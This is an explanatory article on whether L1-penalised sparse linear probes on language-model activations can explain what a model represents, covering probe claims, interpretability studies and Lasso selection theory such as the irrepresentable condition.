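# Sparse linear probes with an L1 penalty: can their coefficients explain what a model represents?

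## What is a sparse linear probe, and what could its coefficients show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, while keeping the network itself fixed, to test whether the network represents some concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool to study the role of intermediate layers. A sparse linear probe uses only a few activations and sets the coefficients of the rest to exactly zero. Researchers get this sparsity by adding an L1 penalty, based on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, when they fit the probe. Some researchers read the resulting list of activations, which is often short, as an explanation of how the model represents the concept.

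### The French example

Take the question of where a language model registers that a text is in French. A researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it is in another language, and runs them all through the model. The model splits each sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the *activation* at that layer, and any single number in it is a *coordinate*. The researcher picks a layer, averages the activations over each sentence, and fits a logistic classifier to the averages:

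$$P(\text{French}\mid a)=\sigma(w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_da_d+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The $a_j$ are the coordinates, the $w_j$ are the coefficients to be fitted, $b$ is an intercept, and $\sigma$ turns any sum into a probability. With three coordinates at 0.1, 2.3 and 0.7, coefficients of 0, 1.5 and 0, and an intercept of −2, the sum is 1.45 and the probability of French is about 0.81. Only the second coordinate affects this result, because the other two coefficients are zero. The coordinates with nonzero coefficients form the *selected set*, which here contains only the second coordinate.

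Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, ran this experiment on text from Europarl, a multilingual corpus of European Parliament proceedings, with seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They capped the number of nonzero coefficients instead of using an L1 penalty. Even with a cap of one, they found neurons active on French text and little else. The exceptions they saw were reasonable, such as the French neuron responding to French names in non-French text.

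Their coordinates were MLP neurons. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the *residual stream*. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer reads the stream, computes a longer list of intermediate values, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. An *MLP neuron* is one of those values after the nonlinearity. Many probes instead use the dimensions of the residual stream as their coordinates.

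Most linear probes are *dense*, meaning that they give weight to every coordinate. Researchers usually fit them with an L2 penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients without making them zero. Any probe, dense or sparse, should be tested on *held-out* examples that were not used to fit it, because a classifier with thousands of coefficients can match a few hundred training labels by luck. Held-out accuracy is the share of those examples that the probe classifies correctly. This number can mislead when one class is rare. If 5% of the sentences are French, a classifier that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn French sentence gets a higher score than a randomly drawn sentence in another language. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

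### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

French is a favourable case, since the models seem to have a neuron more or less dedicated to it. Many concepts have no such neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with small networks that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, so long as few features are present at once. They call this *superposition*. In one of their networks, five features share two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This causes interference, because each feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Superposition could also explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. We can learn rather little about any one of those things from a large coefficient on a polysemantic neuron.

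A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo this mixing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns an activation into a much longer vector of mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from that vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity in the long vector. Each entry of the long vector is a *latent*, with its own direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one intelligible thing. Training uses no labels, so people or other language models have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. Like neurons, latents can serve as the coordinates of a probe.

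### Three claims about a selected coefficient

Suppose one neuron has a large positive coefficient in a probe for French. A reader could interpret this in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

The *prediction claim* is that the selected coordinates predict the concept. A held-out test shows whether this is true, at least for texts that resemble the test set.

The *selection claim* is that these coordinates are the right ones to single out, meaning that they respond to French itself rather than to something that happens to accompany it in the dataset, and that no other set is an equally good choice. A held-out test on the same data can't establish either part. What the probe detects depends heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. Such a probe could score very well without isolating that feature.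 If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "person", because hardly any random tokens concern a person. If it contrasts politicians only with other people, the probe may select a feature for political content in general.

The *use claim* is that the model itself relies on the selected coordinates, and testing it requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues fixed a neuron that identifies French at zero and measured how much the model's loss on French text increased. The loss rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A neuron that identifies French well can therefore matter much less to one model than to another, perhaps because the larger model has other neurons that do similar work.

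In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale and place a successful probe near the bottom. Such a probe supports the claim that an activation carries information about a property and that a decoder of a stated kind can read it out. Claims about the directions of the network's features, or about their causal role, rank higher and need their own evidence. One reason they give is that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks, so a probe can succeed on a property that the trained network's computation never uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the inference from "decodable" to "used" as a common gap between claim and evidence in this field.

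In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe an SAE latent that predicts a label without appearing to represent the concept behind it. They used one dataset to train probes to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT-3.5. They ranked SAE latents by the difference in average activation between the two classes, and a latent near the top reached an AUC of 0.82 on its own. That latent fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They had taken the activations from the last token of each text, and found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space.

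The prediction claim holds, and would hold for any held-out text from the same source, because the test texts have the same endings. The selection claim fails because the latent tracks a quirk of the dataset rather than authorship. The use claim is also unsupported. The model may well use the latent to handle punctuation, but this does not suggest that it uses the latent to recognise machine prose. Kantamneni and colleagues found the latent by comparing class averages rather than through an L1 penalty, but the penalty would not prevent this problem, because it comes from the data. Their ordinary logistic probe on the same dataset was also most active on punctuation.

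However, a coordinate that looks unrelated to a task may still be relevant to it. In the same study, a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989. The latent does respond to Italian concepts, so the mistake was in the description. The best single latent for identifying headlines from the Obama years reached an AUC of 0.782, but it appeared to respond to strings of numbers, which the researchers judged to be spurious. Someone has to check what activates a coordinate to tell these cases apart.

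### Baseline and explanation

Researchers have proposed two uses for a probe of this kind. One is as a baseline. If an elaborate interpretability method cannot detect a concept better than a logistic classifier that takes minutes to fit, its extra complexity is not justified for that task. Kantamneni and colleagues built their study around this argument, using 113 classification datasets and a deliberately strong set of simple baselines. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts and called linear probes "really good and cheap". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends, as a general rule, trying probing and other simple methods first and designing new ones only once those have failed. Probes can be hard to beat. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with synthetic data for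 500 concepts, a linear probe averaged an AUC of 0.940 at concept detection.

Much of this record comes from dense probes, such as the logistic baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues, which has an L2 penalty. Sparse probes have a practical advantage when they have to run all the time. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) fits one L1 logistic probe to each way a model can go wrong when it calls outside tools. After fitting, the detector needs only the handful of neurons with nonzero coefficients.

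The other job is to give an explanation that an auditor can check, so the list itself is the output of interest. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, fitted an L1 logistic classifier to neuron activity during correct and hallucinated answers (fluent but false ones). The classifier kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and they named those with positive weights "hallucination-associated neurons". Although they used the coefficients to choose which neurons to give this name, their case does not rest on the coefficients alone, because they also scaled the neurons up and down to see how the model's behaviour changed.

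*SAE-Audit* (2026) goes further towards an audit. It predicts clinical trial outcomes from trial protocols, fits an L1 logistic regression over SAE latents with verified descriptions, and treats the concepts with nonzero weight as the basis for its evidence. An auditor can read the list of concepts, look up the passages where each is active, and object to any that should not bear on the outcome. But the list can be long. For the classification tasks, it ranged from 40 concepts for sample size to 222 for adverse events, and few auditors will check 222 concepts carefully.

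The L1 probe looked attractive for this second job because it avoids a brute-force search for the best small set of neurons. That search is impractical because 12,000 neurons, roughly the number in the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, form about 290 billion possible sets of three. The L1 penalty replaces the search with a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. In a convex problem, any minimum the solver reaches is as low as the loss can go. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists among the advantages of simple probes that they are light enough for broad sweeps while the model stays frozen.

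The probe also needs no dictionary. Shi and colleagues say probing takes one supervised fit per concept, whereas training a full open suite of SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The model's own neurons may also be better inputs for a probe than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents are, and that about a hundred of them are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

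Finally, the list of coordinates comes with a label. An SAE yields thousands of latents that somebody must interpret, while a probe for French yields coordinates that are at least related to the researcher's own definition of French. However, each new concept needs a new probe, and as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, the separate probes are not guaranteed to fit together into a coherent picture. A probe also cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. *Position* (2025), which defends SAEs, accepts that they perform worse than simple baselines on known concepts and argues that their value lies in finding unknown ones.

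None of these advantages means that a probe that works as a baseline will also work as an explanation. A probe works as a baseline if its held-out AUC is high, and the AUC depends only on the scores the probe assigns to the texts. If two neurons are near copies of each other, a probe on either one would assign almost the same scores and have almost the same AUC, so the choice between them doesn't matter for a baseline. But an explanation consists entirely of which neurons the probe selects, and the L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from such a group more or less arbitrarily.

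Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found this problem when they repeated the hallucination study on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. On biomedical questions, an L1 probe kept 8 of 348,160 neuron features and reached an AUC of 0.974, which is excellent for a detector. They used only questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or not at all, which probably made the test easier. When they fitted an L2 probe to the same features and took its eight largest coefficients, only two of those neurons were among the L1 probe's eight. The overlap was one neuron in ten on general trivia and none in four on a set of web questions. They conclude that researchers should evaluate detection and localization separately, which closely matches the distinction between the prediction claim and the selection claim.

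## How does the L1 penalty choose coordinates, and when does it choose the wrong ones?

Fitting an L1 probe also selects its coordinates. The fit minimises the sum of prediction error and a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Robert Tibshirani introduced the method for linear regression in 1996 as the *Lasso* (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator). Most of the theory concerns that linear version, but a logistic probe selects coordinates in much the same way.

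### The objective

Take $n$ labelled examples and $d$ coordinates, and let $x_{ij}$ be the value of coordinate $j$ on example $i$. For a numerical target $y_i$ with mean zero, the Lasso coefficients minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}w_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no label, with $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0, the logistic version replaces the squared error with the log loss:

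$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log(1+e^{t_i})-y_it_i\Big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|,\qquad t_i=b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}w_j.$$

The intercept $b$ carries no penalty. Write $\hat y_i$ for the prediction on example $i$, which is the fitted value in the linear case and the fitted probability in the logistic case. The *score* of coordinate $j$ is then

$$c_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}\,(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

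It measures how closely the coordinate follows the errors that remain. Raising a coefficient from zero by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the error term by about $c_j\delta$ and increases the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so the move pays only if the score exceeds $\lambda$. At the minimum no move pays, which gives the optimality conditions:

$$c_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\ \text{ if } w_j\neq 0,\qquad |c_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j=0.$$

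Both versions of the objective are convex, so any coefficients that satisfy these conditions are a solution. Every selected coordinate has an absolute score of $\lambda$, and no other coordinate has a higher one.

With a large enough $\lambda$, every coefficient is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, the coordinate with the largest absolute score enters first. Before any coordinate enters, a logistic probe predicts the share $q$ of positive labels for every example, and each coordinate's score is $q(1-q)$ times the difference between its averages in the two classes. The first coordinate to enter is therefore the one whose class averages differ most. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked SAE latents by this kind of difference when they found the full-stop latent, so an L1 probe could easily have selected that latent first.

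### Zeros and shrinkage

The solution is simplest when the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The score of coordinate $j$ is then $z_j-w_j$, where $z_j$ is its covariance with the target, and the optimality conditions give

$$w_j=\mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

This operation is called *soft thresholding*. It moves every covariance towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda$ to exactly zero. An L2 penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ gives $w_j=z_j/(1+\lambda)$ instead, which is zero only if the covariance is itself zero. Here are four coordinates with $\lambda=0.3$:

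| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the target | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| L1 coefficient | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 coefficient | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.04 |

Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, describe the L1 and L2 penalties as forces that pull coefficients towards zero. The L2 pull is proportional to the coefficient's size, so it fades as the coefficient shrinks. The L1 pull has the same strength on every nonzero coefficient, so it pulls the coefficients of weak coordinates all the way to zero.

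The same constant pull makes the surviving coefficients too small. In the table, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.3 from both selected coefficients, which turns a ratio of about 2 to 1 between the covariances into a ratio of 6 to 1 between the coefficients. The selection is sensible, but a reader who takes the relative sizes of the coefficients as relative importance would be misled.

In a logistic probe, the sizes of the coefficients can depend on $\lambda$ even more. If some combination of coordinates separates the two classes perfectly, the coefficients grow without limit as the penalty goes to zero. Hesterberg and colleagues describe this problem as common. Perfect separation is likely when a probe is trained on thousands of neurons and only a few hundred examples.

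### Scale

Because the penalty acts on the coefficients, it depends on the units of the coordinates. Suppose one neuron's values are ten times those of another that carries the same information. The first neuron's coefficient can be a tenth the size for the same effect on the prediction, so its penalty is also a tenth as large, and the probe will select it first. The usual remedy is to *standardise* each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

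Standardising enlarges the activations of neurons that are rarely active. A neuron that is 1 on one example in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so dividing by the standard deviation makes its activations about ten times larger. This may be what the researcher wants for a rare concept, but it also makes a few chance activations count for more. If the coordinates already share a meaningful scale, it may be better to leave them alone. Standardising affects which neurons the probe selects, so a report of selected neurons should say whether the coordinates were standardised.

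### Tuning for prediction

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the probe on part of the data, measure its error on the rest, repeat this with different splits, and keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error. This is a reasonable way to get a good predictor, but it tends to select too many coordinates.

A single number, $\lambda$, controls both which coordinates are selected and how much their coefficients shrink. Suppose 50 of 10,000 uncorrelated coordinates matter and have large coefficients, and let $\tau$ be the standard error of each estimated covariance. For the probe to select fewer than one irrelevant coordinate on average, $\lambda$ must be about $3.9\tau$, which also shrinks each of the 50 relevant coefficients by $3.9\tau$. Prediction error is lowest when $\lambda$ is about $2.2\tau$, because the relevant coefficients shrink much less and the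 irrelevant coordinates that are selected get tiny coefficients. At that setting, the probe selects about 300 irrelevant coordinates along with the 50 relevant ones. Raising $\lambda$ to $3.9\tau$ would remove nearly all the irrelevant ones, but it would more than double the probe's error beyond the unavoidable noise.

Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2020) found the same tendency in simulations in *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection*. They generated 100 independent coordinates, gave 10, 15 or 20 of them a coefficient of 1.25, and set the noise so that the signal explained 90% of the target's variance. They chose $\lambda$ by ten-fold cross-validation and ran 500 datasets per setting. In every setting, the lasso selected more irrelevant coordinates than relevant ones on average.

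They attribute part of this to *shrinkage noise*. Because the penalty makes the coefficients too small, some of each relevant coordinate's effect stays in the probe's errors. Independent coordinates still have small chance correlations in any finite sample, so a few irrelevant ones correlate with these errors and get nonzero coefficients. This can happen even if the target contains no noise.

### The irrepresentable condition

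These false selections have small coefficients, and more data would allow a better compromise. But correlation between coordinates can cause errors that no $\lambda$ removes. To see why, suppose the target is a weighted sum of a few *relevant* coordinates, with no noise. This is a strong assumption for a concept in a language model, but it makes clear which choices are wrong.

Let $S$ be the set of relevant coordinates, $w^*_S$ their true coefficients, and $s$ the vector of their signs, each +1 or −1. All coordinates are standardised. $C_{SS}$ is the matrix of correlations among the relevant coordinates, and $C_{kS}$ is the row of correlations between an irrelevant coordinate $k$ and the relevant ones. Now suppose that the Lasso selects exactly $S$, with the correct signs, and call its coefficients $\hat w_S$. By the optimality conditions, each selected coordinate has a score of $\lambda$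 times its sign, so

$$C_{SS}\,(w^*_S-\hat w_S)=\lambda s,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w^*_S-\hat w_S=\lambda\,C_{SS}^{-1}s.$$

The right-hand side is the shrinkage, now adjusted for correlation. It leaves part of the signal in the errors, and the irrelevant coordinate $k$ may be correlated with that part. Its score is

$$c_k=C_{kS}\,(w^*_S-\hat w_S)=\lambda\,C_{kS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}s.$$

Coordinate $k$ stays out only if this score is no larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. But $\lambda$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is the *irrepresentable condition*, which in its usual strict form reads

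$$\big|\,C_{kS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}s\,\big|<1\qquad\text{for every irrelevant }k.$$

The entries of $C_{kS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ are the coefficients from regressing an irrelevant coordinate $k$ on the relevant coordinates. The condition therefore limits how well the relevant coordinates can reproduce coordinate $k$, after each is given the sign of its coefficient in the target.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named the condition and proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for correct selection. The probability that the Lasso selects the right coordinates with the right signs approaches 1 if the condition holds with some margin and $\lambda$ changes at a suitable rate as the dataset grows. That probability does not approach 1 if the condition fails for a fixed set of coordinates, even with the best possible $\lambda$ for each dataset.

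The derivation also yields a *minimum-signal condition*. A relevant coordinate stays in the probe only if shrinkage does not take its coefficient all the way to zero, which requires

$$|w^*_j|>\lambda\,\big|(C_{SS}^{-1}s)_j\big|\qquad\text{for every relevant }j.$$

*Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) goes through the noiseless proof in detail. The irrepresentable condition keeps the penalty from selecting irrelevant coordinates, and the minimum-signal condition keeps it from omitting relevant ones.

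Noise brings the two conditions into conflict. It adds a random amount to every score, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to keep irrelevant coordinates out. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) states that, in the linear case, the Lasso makes no false selections if $\lambda$ exceeds the noise level and the irrepresentable condition holds with a large enough *margin*, the distance between the condition's quantity and 1. How large $\lambda$ must be depends on this margin.

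With 12,000 neurons, 2,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the largest random score is about $\sqrt{2\ln(12{,}000)/2{,}000}\approx 0.1$. If the neurons are uncorrelated, the margin is 1 and a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.1 is enough. If the margin is only 0.1, $\lambda$ may have to be about 1, and the probe then drops any relevant neuron whose coefficient is much smaller than 1. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) notes that the margin can be very close to zero even when the condition holds.

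A logistic probe has an analogous condition in which each example is weighted by $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$, so the condition depends mostly on how coordinates correlate across the examples the probe is uncertain about. Researchers can't check either condition directly on a real probe, because doing so requires knowing which coordinates are relevant, and the probe is supposed to find those.

### An example with three coordinates

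Zhao and Yu illustrate the failure with two independent coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third that partly copies both:

$$x_3=\tfrac{2}{3}x_1+\tfrac{2}{3}x_2+\tfrac{1}{3}e.$$

Here $e$ is independent noise, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ all have variance 1. The variance of $x_3$ is $\frac49+\frac49+\frac19=1$, so it needs no rescaling. The target depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, $C_{SS}$ is the identity matrix, and $C_{3S}$ is $(\frac23,\frac23)$. If the true coefficients have the same sign, the condition's quantity is $\frac23+\frac23=\frac43$, which is greater than 1, so selection fails. If they have opposite signs, the quantity is $\frac23-\frac23=0$, so selection can succeed.

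With true coefficients of 2 and 3, or −2 and 3, we can solve the optimality conditions exactly for unlimited data:

| $\lambda$ | Coefficients when the truth is (2, 3, 0) | Coefficients when the truth is (−2, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | (0, 0, 0.83) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0.8, 1.8) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5, 0) |
| 0.1 | (1.7, 2.7, 0.3) | (−1.9, 2.9, 0) |

In the same-sign case, the strongest penalty in the table leaves only the irrelevant coordinate, $x_3$, in the probe. Weakening the penalty adds the relevant coordinates but never removes $x_3$. Once all three are in the probe, the coefficient on $x_3$ is exactly $3\lambda$, so it stays positive for every positive $\lambda$. In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 examples, the Lasso also picked $x_3$ first and never dropped it.

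The penalty favors $x_3$ because a coefficient of 1 on $x_3$ contributes nearly the same to the prediction as coefficients of $\frac23$ on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which total $\frac43$. Giving $x_3$ a coefficient of $w_3$ therefore lowers the penalty by $\lambda w_3/3$, but it also brings in some of the noise $e$, which adds $w_3^2/18$ to the error term. When $w_3$ is small, the added error is less than the reduction in penalty, and the sum of error and penalty is lowest at $w_3=3\lambda$. If the coefficients on $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, using $x_3$ doesn't lower the penalty, because any weight on $x_3$ that replaces part of one coefficient requires the other to be larger.

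In a language model, $x_3$ could be a polysemantic neuron that responds to two features, both of which are evidence for the concept. A probe with a strong L1 penalty might select only that neuron and leave out two others that each respond to just one of the features.

### How demanding the condition is

The correlation between $x_3$ and each relevant coordinate is fairly high, at 0.67, but selection can fail at much weaker correlations when there are more relevant coordinates. Gauraha and Parui consider four uncorrelated relevant coordinates and a fifth, irrelevant one whose correlation with each of them is $\rho$. If all four coefficients have the same sign, the condition's quantity is $4\rho$, so selection can fail once $\rho$ reaches 0.25. A researcher checking a correlation matrix for near copies would probably not notice a value of 0.25.

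Zhao and Yu show that, with $q$ relevant coordinates, the condition holds if every correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$ by some fixed proportion. This limit is 0.11 for 5 relevant coordinates and 0.01 for 50. In a sample of 2,000 examples, even two independent coordinates typically have a chance correlation of about 0.02, which is above the limit for 50. But the limit is set for the worst arrangement of correlations, and the condition can hold with correlations well above it. For instance, it holds for any number of relevant coordinates if the correlation between coordinates decays geometrically with the distance between them in some ordering.

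To see how often the condition holds without such structure, Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices, 1,000 for each setting. The table gives the percentage that satisfied it when all the true coefficients were positive:

| Share of coordinates that are relevant | 8 coordinates | 32 coordinates | 128 coordinates | 256 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 100% | 83.1% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
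| One quarter | 72.7% | 22.3% | under 1% | 0% |
| One half | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Neural activations are not random matrices, so these figures do not apply directly to a layer of 12,000 neurons. A probe with few relevant neurons would also be much sparser than any case in the table. But the trend is clear, and *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) uses the same difficulty to explain why the Lasso tends to include many false positives when there are many variables.

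The condition also predicts selection errors fairly well in finite samples. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu generated 100 random designs, each with 100 examples, little noise, and 32 coordinates, 5 of them relevant. Of these designs, 67 violated the condition. The Lasso's path of solutions nearly always included the right set when the quantity was below 0.8, and rarely did when it was above 1.3.

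### Near copies

If only one coordinate is relevant, the irrepresentable condition is easy to satisfy. It only requires the correlation between that coordinate and each irrelevant one to be below 1, which is true unless an irrelevant coordinate is an exact copy of the relevant one. Near copies still cause a lot of trouble in practice, but for a different reason.

Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the best total weight for them is 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all give the same probe output and the same L1 penalty, since their absolute values add up to 1, so all three are solutions. An L2 penalty has a unique solution, the even split, because the sum of squares is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.58 for (0.3, 0.7) and 1 for (1, 0). The *elastic net* adds an L2 term to the L1 penalty to spread weight across correlated coordinates.

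The L1 solution a researcher gets depends on the software. A common algorithm, coordinate descent, updates one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed. If it starts from zero, the first copy it updates gets all the weight. The score of the second copy is then exactly $\lambda$, so its coefficient stays at zero. The order of the columns in the data file therefore determines which neuron appears in the explanation.

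When the copies are not quite exact, the solution is unique but depends heavily on noise. Let $y=x_1+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1, and let an irrelevant $x_2$ have a correlation $r$ with $x_1$ in the sample. Before anything enters the probe, the score of $x_1$ exceeds that of $x_2$ by $1-r$ on average. The noise in this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)/n}$. The advantage of $x_1$, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

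$$z=\frac{1-r}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)/n}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n(1-r)}{2}}.$$

With $r=0.99$, $\sigma=1$ and $n=200$, the advantage is 0.01 and the noise is also 0.01, so $z=1$. A normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean about 16% of the time. In roughly one sample in six, then, $x_2$ has the higher score and enters first, and a penalty strong enough to keep a single coordinate will keep the wrong one. The table shows how the chance varies:

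| Correlation $r$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Examples $n$ | $z$ | Chance that $x_2$ scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 800 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 800 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 200 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 200 | 3.16 | under 0.1% |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of examples needed, and making the copies ten times closer (from 0.99 to 0.999) multiplies it by ten. The risk is greater if a neuron has several near copies, because the probe may select any of them instead.

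A weaker penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it allows both coordinates to have nonzero coefficients. The margin here is only 0.01. With 200 examples and unit noise, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 selects $x_1$ alone in about 69% of samples, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 does so in about 54%. With 2,000 examples, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 does so in 94%. Selection does succeed with enough examples, as Zhao and Yu's theorem states, but 200 labelled sentences are far too few to rely on that.

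This error is hard to detect from the probe's accuracy, because using $x_2$ in place of $x_1$ raises the unexplained variance only from 1 to about 1.02.

Correlation between coordinates can also make the Lasso drop relevant ones. In a second set of simulations, Freijeiro-González and colleagues divided 100 coordinates into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9 within each group. When some groups contained two relevant coordinates, the Lasso tended to miss some of the relevant ones, choose more or less at random between correlated coordinates, and include irrelevant ones. Larger samples did not seem to fix this. A neuron that the probe leaves out may therefore still carry information about the concept.

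### Good predictions from the wrong set

A Lasso fit can predict well even when its selection is badly wrong. Gauraha and Parui prove this in a few lines. The true coefficients are one of the candidates that the Lasso could return, so the solution's total cost is no higher than theirs. Without noise, the true coefficients have no prediction error and cost only their penalty. The solution's error term therefore cannot exceed that penalty, and it follows that

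$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\le 2\lambda\sum_j|w^*_j|.$$

The same argument holds with noise, but with a different constant. It does not depend on the correlations between coordinates, so a probe can predict well even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the three-coordinate example with same-sign coefficients and $\lambda=0.1$, the mean squared difference between the probe's output and the target is 0.03, while the variance of the target is 13. The probe explains 99.8% of the variance even though one of the three coordinates it uses is irrelevant.

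The coefficients can also be nearly right even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, proved that the total squared error of the Lasso's coefficients still goes to zero as the data grow, so long as the number of relevant coordinates is small relative to the number of examples and no small group of coordinates comes too close to being linearly dependent. The selected set then includes every relevant coordinate with a large enough coefficient. It may also include irrelevant ones, but their coefficients are small.

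Their example is a signal that sums two sine waves with nearly the same frequency, observed at 200 time points. The candidate coordinates are sine waves at many frequencies. A wave with a frequency halfway between the two true ones resembles both true waves, as $x_3$ resembles $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it violates the condition. The Lasso usually selected both true waves, but it also selected the halfway wave at every penalty, even without noise. With a well-chosen penalty, the coefficient on the halfway wave was much smaller than those on the true waves.

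Meinshausen and Yu conclude that the Lasso is still useful if a second step discards the small coefficients. Their result suggests that a large coefficient is better evidence of relevance than one that is merely nonzero. Other approaches include the adaptive Lasso, which uses a first fit to adjust the penalties in a second, and stability selection, which looks for coordinates that reappear across subsamples.

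This advice works only if the penalty is mild. At $\lambda=0.1$ in the three-coordinate example, the false coefficient is 0.3 and the true ones are 1.7 and 2.7, so a cut-off of 1 would separate them. At $\lambda=0.5$, the false coefficient is 1.5 and the true ones are 0.5 and 1.5, so no cut-off separates them. A strong penalty produces the short list that an auditor wants, but the coefficient sizes are least reliable when the penalty is strong.

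The advice also doesn't help with near copies. If two neurons are identical, different sets of coefficients give the same outputs, and Meinshausen and Yu accept that no method could recover the true set from the data. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, their individual coefficients mean little without a great deal of data, although their sum may be well determined.

### No more coordinates than examples

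The number of examples, $n$, also limits how many coordinates a solution needs. When there are more coordinates than examples, there is always a Lasso solution with at most $n$ nonzero coefficients. Suppose a solution has more than $n$. The selected columns of data are then linearly dependent, so we can shift weight among them without changing any prediction on the training set. As long as no coefficient changes sign, the L1 penalty changes linearly with the size of the shift. At an optimal solution the penalty must stay constant, since otherwise shifting in one direction would reduce it. We can therefore keep shifting without changing the penalty until some coefficient reaches zero, and repeat the process until at most $n$ nonzero coefficients remain.

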